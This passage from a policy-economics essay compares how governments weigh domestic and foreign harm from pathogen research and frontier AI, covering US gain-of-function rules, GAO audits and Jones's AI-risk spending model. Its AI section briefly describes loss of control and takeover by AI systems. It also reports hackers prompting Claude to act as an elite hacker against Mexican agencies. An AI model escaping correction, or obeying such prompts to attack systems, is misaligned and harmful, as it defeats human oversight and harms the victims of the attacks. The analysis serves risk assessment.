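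Officials have given both domestic and global reasons for oversight. When the US health department (HHS) called on other countries to join the effort, it warned that the research could threaten "global health and security". A joint statement HHS published the same day describes an "America First approach" to research and promises that federally supported work will serve the American people. It also expresses hope that better standards will make the world safer.

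Measures that help foreigners but not Americans would be one way to tell the two motives apart, but the policy contains none. It also omits some measures that would help Americans. Cutting off a grant does not make a foreign laboratory safer, and the laboratory may continue with other money. In the earlier illustration, a laboratory in a small country imposed an expected loss of $2 billion on a larger country with an h of 4 per cent. Paying to reduce that laboratory's risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 40,000 would cost the larger country about $300 million and cut its expected loss by $1.9 billion.

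The United States has paid for safer laboratories abroad through other programmes, notably the Defense Department's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. The 2026 policy mentions the aim of improving laboratory safety worldwide but creates no programme to pay for it. Its foreign rules therefore seem to reflect rivalry and concern about harm reaching the United States more than concern for foreigners. However, concern for Americans could also justify such a programme.

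### The government's case and its critics

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the government had "a duty to protect the American people" and should not fund research that could endanger them. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) described the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such research. He also said the great majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and HHS emphasised that work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests could continue.

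Officials also argue that the old rules used the wrong criterion. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could lead to. A list is easier to apply, but it can miss a harmless microbe that an experiment makes dangerous.

Microbiologists replied that the new definitions were too vague for such severe penalties. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the policy does not clearly distinguish "dangerous" research, which is forbidden, from "potential dangerous" research, which may go ahead after review. It adds that the policy now treats as dangerous some research that fully complied with earlier rules. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding the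 rest of the world to American standards. Within the United States, he preferred investing in safer facilities and training to risking a ban on useful research.

Some critics went further. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

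Lipsitch's doubts are more telling because he has long wanted stricter controls. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He had cautiously supported the 2025 order, including its stricter enforcement and its attempt to reach privately funded research. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he said he would have been "95% supportive" if the Bush or Biden administration had written it, but worried about how the Trump administration would carry it out.

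The government and ASM both base their arguments on the safety of Americans, so they mainly disagree about how large the domestic gains and harms are. This supports the idea that danger at home dominates American policy, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether the government has weighed that danger correctly.

### Guidance and lists by December 2026

The policy depends on guidance, lists and a review body that did not exist when the White House released it. Counted from 20 July, its deadlines were as follows:

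| Task | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the independent review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Publish the list of foreign entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Issue guidance to research institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Set up institutions' own review panels | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

The text gives agencies a second deadline of 180 days for guidance on their own missions and powers. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline for guidance and keeps the projects flagged in 2025 on hold until NIH issues its own requirements.

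Universities were still waiting for guidance under the policy in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, advised institutions to keep monitoring agencies for it. The University of Oregon's *Updates on Federal Actions Related to Research* included news from November but no such guidance. It described separate Agriculture Department rules, in force since June, that treat China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern. Unless NIH issued its requirements in the second half of November, the flagged projects were still on hold in early December.

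A delay in writing the rules prolongs the ban on those projects. That protects the public if the work is dangerous, but it also holds up harmless projects that a review might have cleared. The review body has not yet begun work, so it gives no extra scrutiny to research that the 2025 search missed.

The ban is also not a law, so a later administration could replace it, as this one replaced the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists bills that would ban federal funding for gain-of-function research or require independent federal review of it.

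### Attention and full weight

The timing of these decisions suggests that governments pay attention to danger at home. Britain made notification compulsory after a death in Birmingham, and the United States paused funding after mistakes in federal laboratories. But a government acted in each of these cases, so they cannot show how often governments received similar warnings and did nothing. British officials had relied on voluntary controls even after the deaths of 1973.

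The reasons officials gave are weaker evidence than the timing. Politicians answer to voters, so they have reason to mention voters' safety whatever their motives. The 2025 order also let the new administration blame its predecessor and China for COVID-19. The Cambridge case is more persuasive, because the council commissioned a study by local residents and relaxed its restrictions after the study found them stricter than necessary.

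To give a harm its full weight, a government must respond to its expected size, which requires some estimate of its probability. Accidents are a poor substitute for that estimate. The danger from enhanced influenza viruses was much the same just before the anthrax incident of June 2014 as just after it, although officials had learned something about human error. A government that waits for an accident will underweight a risk that has not yet produced one, and may overreact when one occurs. Gryphon Scientific could not reliably estimate the absolute risk in its study, and the 2026 policy bans the research without including an estimate.

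## Evidence that harm at home is underweighted too

When the funding pause ended in December 2017, the US health department began reviewing enhanced-pathogen research before funding it. The record of these reviews shows how officials treated the danger when no recent accident was drawing attention to it. A government that gave full weight to harm at home would have had reason to make the reviews thorough.

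### The 2017 review framework

The department's rules, known as the framework, covered research that would make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. They defined such a pathogen as one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause significant illness or death. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an agency considering a grant first decided whether it could reasonably anticipate that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, it referred the project to a group of officials from across the department.

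The group judged the project by eight criteria, including whether the scientists could answer the same question equally well in a less risky way and whether their institution could respond quickly to an accident. The group then advised the agency, which could reject the advice.

The group could review a project only if the agency that might fund it asked. By September 2022 it had reviewed three, all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds most of this research. Two were avian influenza projects that had come under the 2014 pause, and both resumed after the review. The group also found the third acceptable, provided the scientists took extra precautions. NIH funded that project after the scientists switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

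Gerald Epstein, who helped write the White House guidance behind the framework, said in an Undark interview, *Overseeing the Research That Might Start a Pandemic*, that there had been only four referrals by 2024. He had expected many more. Yet in a survey of biosafety officers at research institutions, 10 to 20 per cent said their institution did the kind of research that needed this review. Epstein thought the officers might have misunderstood which research the rules covered, or scientists might be doing such research without knowing it needed a review.

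The true number of projects may well be small. NIH identified only 21 that contained experiments subject to the 2014 pause, and the framework left out vaccine production and the monitoring of natural viruses. But the framework also excluded some research that later worried officials. NIH paid the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. NIH officials told GAO that the grant fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect humans. After the scientists reported in the project's second year that they had already combined parts of different viruses, NIH identified a risk and attached a special condition to the next year's funding.

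### What auditors and advisers found in 2023

GAO judges oversight of rare but serious dangers by five criteria: the ability to perform reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence and enforcement authority. It found shortcomings in the framework's reviews and transparency.

The reviews were flawed because the department had never explained how likely a dangerous result had to be before an agency should "reasonably" anticipate it. One expert told the auditors that some people might take this to mean more likely than not, and others certain. On either reading, an experiment with a one-in-three chance of producing a pandemic pathogen would escape review. NIH officials considered the wording clear, although their own infectious-disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

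The department also did not publish who belonged to the review group or how it applied its criteria. Officials said staff had received threats and that details of a review could expose scientists' unpublished ideas. GAO accepted these concerns but could not tell whether the reviewers had the right expertise. It did find that the conditions NIH placed on the two avian influenza projects matched the group's advice.

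The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dangerous research, criticised the framework's definition of a pandemic pathogen. According to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board warned in a January 2023 draft report that officials might overlook some research if they concentrated on pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. It recommended including pathogens that were only moderately transmissible.

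Such a definition can miss a great deal of harm at home. More than 98 per cent of people who caught COVID-19 survived, yet the disease killed more than a million Americans because it infected so many.

### The delay after COVID-19

In January 2020, the health department first asked the board to examine the policy. The pandemic interrupted this work until February 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. NIH sent the final report to the health secretary in March 2023, as it announced in its *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023).

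On 6 May 2024, more than four years after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, the White House responded with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which was to take effect a year later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a major step forward and said it followed more than two years of dialogue. The Trump administration then ordered a revision or replacement, which arrived in July 2026.

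In 2014 the government paused funding within four months of the anthrax incident in Atlanta. After COVID-19 began, it did not impose a pause until 2025. Consultation takes time, and hurried rules might have stopped useful work during a pandemic, but an earlier pause would have given officials time to write permanent rules.

By December 2025, the department had also not carried out two of GAO's recommendations from 2023, to define "reasonably anticipated" and to publish more about its reviews. This was unusual, as GAO reports that federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations it had made over a decade on the safety and security of pathogen research.

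### Research without federal money

The 2017 framework applied only to projects seeking money from the health department. The 2024 policy covered certain types of federally funded research across the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). A scientist with private funding could usually avoid these reviews.

The main exception is work with "select agents", a set of listed dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories must register with the government to possess them, whoever pays for the research. If a private laboratory enhances a microbe that is not on the list, the health department has no power to oversee the work and may not know the laboratory exists.

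White House officials told GAO that the rules focused on federal grants because federal money was thought to pay for most of this research, but the officials could not say how much of it was privately funded. In 2009 GAO had recommended that a single body regularly evaluate all high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed. In 2016 the biosecurity board asked the government to consider ways to oversee the most worrying research regardless of who paid for it. Ten years later, the US Government policy leaves that task to a working group, whose options include legislation.

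Epstein said Congress avoids legislating on research because its members usually lack the technical knowledge to regulate a fast-moving field and because a badly written law is hard to amend. Neither reason depends on where the victims of an accident would live. He also pointed out that keeping a barrel of anthrax in a basement without permission is a crime, so a neighbour can call the police. Someone who enhances an unlisted virus in a private laboratory may be breaking no law, in which case the police have nothing to investigate.

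The gap would do little harm if no private laboratories did such research, but Epstein did not know whether any did. Finding out would probably be worthwhile. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a laboratory working on transmissible avian influenza would cause about 70 expected American deaths a year, a loss of $700 million if each death is valued at $10 million. Even with only a 1 per cent chance that such a laboratory exists, the expected loss would be $7 million a year. On Klotz's much lower estimate, that loss would be about $70,000 a year, which might not justify a national survey.

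### Spending on pandemic prevention

Federal spending also indicates how much weight officials place on pandemics, whether natural or man-made. The health department has four main programmes for developing and stockpiling vaccines, medicines and equipment for emergencies. Congress gave them about $2.3 billion in the 2020 budget, which became law just before the Covid-19 pandemic, and about $3.1 billion in the 2023 budget. The programmes also prepare for chemical and nuclear attacks, and they mostly improve the response to a pandemic rather than prevent one.

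In March 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats. Congress, which had approved about $4.6 trillion for the COVID-19 response and economic recovery, did not provide it. The Department of Health and Human Services started a separate $5 billion programme in 2023 for better coronavirus vaccines and treatments. In August 2025, under a new administration, the department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections.

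These sums are small beside the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States. If a pandemic of that size has a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the expected loss to Americans is $160 billion a year. The extra $800 million in the 2023 budget would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.5 per cent. The administration's request, at about $17.6 billion a year, would have had to reduce it by about 11 per cent to pay for itself.

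Nobody has shown that the larger programme would have achieved this, so Congress may have been right to doubt some of it. But the calculation leaves out foreign deaths, so neglect of foreigners cannot explain the low spending. Either officials thought further precautions would achieve very little, or they underweighted harm to Americans.

### Causes that do not depend on borders

Several ordinary features of government could lead officials to underweight a pandemic's harm even if all of it stayed at home.

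Agencies may be reluctant to restrict research they exist to support. Under the 2017 framework, the funding agency decided which projects to refer for review and what to do with the advice. NIH reduced this conflict by asking committees to check for projects that needed referral, but the agency still made the final funding decision. Congress had faced a similar conflict with nuclear power, and in 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the commission had both promoted the industry and regulated its safety.

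The gains from research also go largely to a small group, while the risk falls on everyone. Klotz estimates the expected loss from one avian influenza laboratory at about $7 million a year, which is 2 cents per American. Few people would write to Congress over so small a loss, but the scientists in that laboratory might lose their jobs if it closed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot to lose organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Scientists can therefore win the argument even when the public has more to lose in total.

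Short terms of office weaken the incentive further. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, a president has about a 96 per cent chance of completing a four-year term without a pandemic like COVID-19. The costs of prevention come immediately, but a later president may receive the benefit.

Natural disasters provide evidence that governments underweight harm even when nearly all of it falls at home. In a 2009 study of American elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Floods and storms in the United States harm mainly Americans, yet politicians had little reason to prevent that harm.

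When a probability is both very small and disputed, officials can choose a convenient estimate. A funding agency that preferred Fouchier's figures to Lipsitch and Inglesby's could call almost any experiment safe.

Officials may also expect to escape blame. The laboratory explanation of the 1977 influenza took about three decades to gain acceptance, and the origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. If investigators could trace only one in five laboratory pandemics to its source, an official who cared only about avoiding blame would count only a fifth of the risk.

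Military aims can outweigh even obvious danger to citizens. The facility at Sverdlovsk was making anthrax for weapons after the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning them. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The United States also endangered its own people by carrying out about 100 above-ground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, which spread fallout over nearby towns. Congress agreed only in 1990 to compensate some of the people who became ill.

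These cases are strong evidence against the premise that governments fully weigh harm at home. A self-interested government that fully weighed the deaths at Sverdlovsk would at least have told doctors what they were treating. But both governments may have believed that the weapons would save more of their citizens than the accidents and tests would kill. Prestige can have a similar effect on civilian research, because leading the world in biology brings a country status whether or not a particular experiment is safe.

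### The case for light oversight

Officials may have had good reasons for reviewing so few projects. The literature GAO examined for its 2026 report identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from enhanced-pathogen research. The American Society for Microbiology said that the research had caused no known laboratory infections. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought that critics overstated the risks because they distrusted scientists and health officials.

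Others warned that stricter rules could themselves lead to deaths. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that 150 virologists had cautioned against "unwarranted constraints on pandemic preparation and response". Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, told the biosecurity board that more regulation could interfere with efforts to track bird flu. On this view, harm at home was a reason for restraint in regulating, because Americans would suffer if the next pandemic arrived before scientists understood the virus.

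The framework may also have influenced scientists who never went through it. A researcher who expected a long review might have designed a safer experiment from the start, as the scientists on the third project eventually did. The number of completed reviews would not show this effect.

An official who accepted Fouchier's estimate of the risk and expected large benefits would have been right to allow most of this research, so light oversight does not prove neglect. But the lack of known accidents is weak evidence of safety when few laboratories do the work. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier, 100 laboratory-years without an infection would still be compatible with an infection rate of 3 per cent per laboratory-year.

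The defence also depends on officials having judged the risk, although Gryphon Scientific's study had given them no reliable absolute figure for it. The department then went years without defining which projects needed review, and White House officials did not know how much private research there was. A government that had weighed the danger and found it small would probably have had better answers to both questions. Scientific freedom is a stronger justification for individual experiments than for this lack of information.

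### Do small countries have laxer rules?

If governments neglect only the foreign share of harm, small countries should have laxer safety rules than large ones. Canada has about 0.5 per cent of the world's population, the Netherlands 0.2 per cent and the United States 4.2 per cent. In the main version of the earlier spending model, the Canadian government would accept about nine times as much risk as the American government, and the Dutch government about 20 times as much.

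Canada's rules do not fit this prediction. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared official documents from ten G20 members with ten main parts of American laboratory guidance, and Canada's were comparable on all ten parts. Canadian law is stricter in one respect, since that American guidance is only advice, while Canada has required a licence since 2015 for most work with human pathogens, including in private laboratories.

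The Netherlands also regulates private laboratories. It follows a European Union directive that requires official consent before a laboratory begins high-risk work with genetically modified microbes, regardless of who pays. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his paper on H5N1 to an American journal, but it granted the licence. He had already done the experiment in Rotterdam with money from NIH. The Netherlands would bear a very small share of any pandemic's harm and the United States a share about 20 times larger, yet officials in both countries had allowed the research.

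Other evidence fits the prediction better. GAO found the EU's documents comparable on nine of the ten parts, but they lacked some elements of a security programme, including oversight of research that someone could misuse. The United States has also gone further than either country by banning federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

Three countries are too few to settle the question. All three are rich democracies with close scientific ties, so their rules may be similar for reasons unrelated to population. GAO measured other countries against American guidance, so none could score higher than the United States. It also did not assess how well any of them enforced their rules. The Netherlands is a poor example of a small regulator because many of its rules come from the EU, which has a larger share of the world's population (about 5.5 per cent) than the United States.

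### Anthrax and pandemic viruses

Comparing different microbes within one country avoids some of these problems. Nearly all the harm from an anthrax accident in an American laboratory would fall on Americans, whereas most of the harm from an accident with a pandemic virus would fall abroad. If the US government ignored only foreign harm, its rules would be stricter for anthrax than for pandemic viruses, relative to the worldwide harm expected from each.

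In some respects, US rules are stricter for anthrax than for viruses that can cause pandemics. Anthrax is a select agent, so every laboratory that keeps it must register, submit to inspection and have its staff vetted. In 2012 the government created a stricter tier within the select agent list and included anthrax, but left out the 1918 influenza virus and the virus that causes SARS. The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on the list in January 2023.

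The reasons for these decisions do not suggest indifference to foreigners. The stricter tier is for agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and letters containing anthrax had already killed five people in 2001. The tier also includes smallpox and Ebola, which can both spread across borders. When officials decide what to list, the law requires them to consider how contagious an agent is, how badly it harms people, and whether treatments and vaccines exist, but not where the victims would live.

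Officials at the CDC, which runs much of the programme, said they had left the COVID-19 virus off the list because including it would have hindered the pandemic response. Clinics would have had to report every positive sample, and only registered laboratories could have developed treatments. The law allowed emergency exemptions, but for no more than 60 days. In June 2023 the CDC asked for broader powers to grant exemptions, according to GAO.

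The CDC did list some hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses in November 2021, after an official at a research institution voluntarily told the agency about planned experiments. In October 2022, scientists at Boston University described a hybrid they had made from two strains of the COVID-19 virus, which the listing did not cover. The rules therefore depended partly on what laboratories chose to disclose and on which viruses scientists combined, and neither is a good measure of expected harm to Americans or anyone else.

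The comparison with anthrax may suggest that the government underweights pandemic risk to its own citizens. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five Americans, an average of about 0.2 deaths a year nationwide since then. Klotz's estimate implies about 0.7 expected American deaths a year from a single laboratory working on transmissible avian influenza. If that is right, a government that counted only American deaths should be at least as strict about such a laboratory as about one that keeps anthrax. Natural avian influenza viruses of this type are also select agents, but not in the stricter tier.

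This conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. On Fouchier's figures, the influenza laboratory would be far less dangerous than the record suggests anthrax is. That record may also understate the danger from anthrax, since Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated in 1993 that a large attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. A better test would compare how much governments spend to prevent each expected death at home across many agents, but the accident records this requires do not exist.

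## How much of an AI catastrophe's harm would fall at home

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, the regulating country is the one that oversees the developer, usually the United States or China. American developers produced nearly 65 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024 and Chinese developers about 24 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The two countries have about 21 per cent of the world's people, so nearly four-fifths of humanity lives under governments that oversee few of the leading models.

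How much of an AI catastrophe's harm would fall at home depends on what goes wrong. Companies often deploy AI outside the country where they built it, and Bengio and colleagues note that the harm may also occur abroad. Without strong international coordination, they write, governments will find it harder to address such externalities or to stop firms from relocating to escape strict rules. But coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with regulation and can require long negotiations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes some hazards as hard for a single actor to manage once deployment crosses borders.

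### Loss of control

Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. If such systems killed everyone, the death rate would be the same in every country, so h would exactly equal a country's share of world population, which is 4.2 per cent for the United States. Age and medical care, which shift h in a pandemic, would make no difference.

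The American share would therefore be about the same as in a severe pandemic, but the loss would be far greater. The deadliest pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would kill 23 per cent of the population, whereas extinction would kill all 340 million Americans. A purely self-interested American government would ignore the roughly 96 per cent of the harm that fell abroad, but it would still have a very strong reason to prevent the catastrophe.

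AI systems might instead take power and leave most people alive. The American share of the harm would then depend on what counts as the loss. If everyone's loss of a say over the future counts equally, the share is still 4.2 per cent. If the loss is measured in income, it is closer to a quarter, roughly the American share of world output.

A less serious failure would do most harm where people rely on the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models underpin services in health care, finance and education around the world, so a single fault can spread through all of them. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Rich countries that build the models and use them heavily would probably bear a larger share of the harm than their share of world population.

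Some individual harms fall entirely abroad. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal.

### Misuse

A person who misuses AI can choose the victims, so population is a poor guide to who will suffer. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group broke into nine Mexican government agencies using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the group took 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company that investigated the breach,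 found Spanish-language prompts telling Claude to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks and write scripts to exploit them.

The United States was the regulating country for both developers, but the stolen records belonged to Mexicans, so almost all of the harm fell outside the United States.

Other attacks have reached the United States. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that hackers have used AI since at least October 2026 to attack organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. The American cybersecurity agency has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* describes suspected Chinese hackers using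 an AI-driven tool to penetrate American intelligence networks. If an attack like this used an American model, h would be close to 1 for the United States, but if the same attack used a Chinese model, h would be close to 0 for China.

Attackers may prefer victims with weak defences or victims with valuable secrets, and the two are often in different countries. In a campaign that researchers discovered in June 2026, Chinese attackers used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to target government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, and financial firms in Europe, Australia and Asia. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks on government* (2026), their activity against the United States had only reached reconnaissance. A government has little selfish reason to restrict a model if it expects attackers to choose foreign victims,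 but more reason than its population would suggest if it expects to be a favourite target.

Which countries a biological attack harmed would depend on the microbe. A contagious virus would spread from wherever the attacker released it, so h would be close to the figure for a natural pandemic. Anthrax would harm mainly the country under attack.

| Type of harm | American share | What determines the share |
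|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4.2% | Population |
| Loss of power to AI without mass death | About 4% to 25% | Whether the loss is counted per person or by income |
| Fault in a widely used system | Probably above 4.2% | Where people rely on the system |
| Cyberattack | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | The attacker's choice of target, and its defences |
| Attack with a contagious microbe | About 4% to 6%, if it resembled COVID-19 | Population, age and medical care |
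| Attack with a non-contagious microbe | Close to 0 or 100% | Where the attacker releases it |

### Jones's calculation

Jones estimated how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. His main estimate counts only people alive today and values their lives at the American rate, so it tests whether harm at home could justify precautions against extinction.

Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies commonly use as the value of a statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US output of about $85,000 per person. The $100,000 covers the value of all of a person's remaining years, so it need not come out of a single year's income. If the danger lay 10 to 20 years ahead, Jones estimates that spending 5 to 10 per cent of income each year could be appropriate.

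Jones puts COVID-19's mortality at about 0.3 per cent and the economic activity that Americans gave up in response at nearly 4 per cent of GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones does not claim that 4 per cent was the right amount for COVID-19. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues calculated that society would give up 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 per cent of people.

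These sums assume that the money would eliminate the risk. To allow for spending that only reduces it, Jones derives the condition

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Ten million dollars is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so the best level of spending is also about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

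His full model uses a curve like the one in the earlier laboratory illustration, except that some of the risk remains however much the country spends:

risk = r × [(1 − f) + f × e^(−ax)]

Here r is the risk without any spending, f is the fraction that spending can remove, a is the effectiveness of spending, and x is the share of GDP spent each year. In the main version r is 1 per cent, f is one half and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which would, Jones notes, cut the total from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Even with these modest returns, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

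| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk varied from 0 to 2 per cent, the fraction of it that could be removed from none to all, and the share of that removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the simulations. It was zero in about 33 per cent, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

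Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The result would be very different for a small country. In the main version, the first dollar of American spending brings Americans benefits worth roughly three to four dollars. If a dollar reduces the risk equally whoever spends it, and people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of income, then a country's benefit from its first dollar is proportional to the size of its economy. The Dutch economy is less than a twentieth the size of the American one, so the Netherlands would gain less than 20 cents from its first dollar and would spend nothing. Apart from the United States, China is the only country whose economy is large enough to make spending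 worthwhile on these assumptions.

### Objections to the calculation

In her comment, Chevalier accepted that society should invest significantly if forecasts of the risk are right, but doubted that COVID-19 shows how much governments would pay. She argued that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, whereas spending to prevent extinction, like asteroid defence, would protect everyone. This objection bears more on what governments will do than on what they should do. Each government has a reason to wait for another to pay, but Americans would gain the same protection however many foreigners shared it.

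Chevalier's evidence on actual spending was also discouraging. In September 2025 she observed that Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's simplicity and transparency but questioned its comparison with COVID-19. COVID-19 clearly killed individual people and had well-defined precautions, whereas AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would buy. He suggested climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on climate mitigation, although climate trends are more predictable and climate catastrophes more concrete than those of AI.

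He also asked about catastrophes that Jones leaves out because they do not kill people, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of economic and political power. Many proposed safety measures would affect AI development itself, so their cost is hard to separate from the benefits of AI. Jones also models a single decision, whereas a government could learn about the danger as AI spreads. On the other hand, a government that disliked unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible probability, which would justify spending more.

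The effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and Jones's range of 0 to 99 per cent covers almost every possible answer. The 65 per cent figure therefore reflects the ranges he chose, not the probability that spending would be worthwhile. His result is still useful because it shows how far his assumptions must change to justify spending nothing. Assuming an initial risk of 0.1 per cent, with the other assumptions unchanged, would be enough.

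### Defences at home

Vaccines, closed borders and distance lowered some countries' share of the harm from COVID-19. A country that can protect itself in these ways has a weaker selfish reason to control the danger at its source.

Cyberattacks are the AI threat that a country can do most to defend against at home. Organisations can repair faulty software, isolate critical systems and keep backups. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability that would help defenders as much as attackers. But defenders in critical sectors have been slow to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a constraint that attackers don't face. It remains uncertain which side will benefit more.

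Only some of these defences protect foreigners. A repair to widely used software helps everyone who installs it. But developers have restricted some cybersecurity products to vetted organisations. If most of those organisations were in the developer's own country, that country's share of the harm would fall. Distance offers no protection. Wealth has mixed effects, because a rich country can afford better security but has more to steal.

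A country would have the same defences against a biological attack as against a pandemic, but they would be less reliable than against an accident abroad. An attacker could release a microbe inside the country, where closing the border would not help, or choose one for which no vaccine exists.

Borders do little to contain the AI models themselves. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody can recall published weights, that publication makes the safeguards easier to remove, and that users can run the model where nobody monitors it. Copies of a model can therefore remain usable indefinitely, whereas an outbreak can die out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of such models a shared international interest,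 because the risks spread across borders irreversibly.

A company that keeps its AI model's weights private can block an attacker's account in any country. This protects both foreigners and citizens, as a filter on a laboratory's exhaust does.

Loss of control has no obvious equivalent of a vaccine. Travel restrictions would not help, because an AI system would not need to travel with people. A country could cut itself off from foreign computer networks at great economic cost, but it would still be exposed to weapons or microbes that the system used elsewhere. The country hosting the system's data centres might be able to shut them down in time, but that would protect the whole world and leave that country's share of any remaining harm unchanged.

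Self-interest therefore favours different policies for different dangers. A government worried about cyberattacks might strengthen its own networks and leave foreigners exposed to the models its companies sell. But a government worried about extinction could not protect only its own people, so it would have to make the systems themselves safer, at home and, if it could, abroad.

### The evidence for each danger

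Records from many countries show who died in past pandemics and how often pandemics occur. Estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents vary widely, but they at least start from laboratories' records. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so estimates of its probability are based on argument, expert judgement and tests of recent systems.

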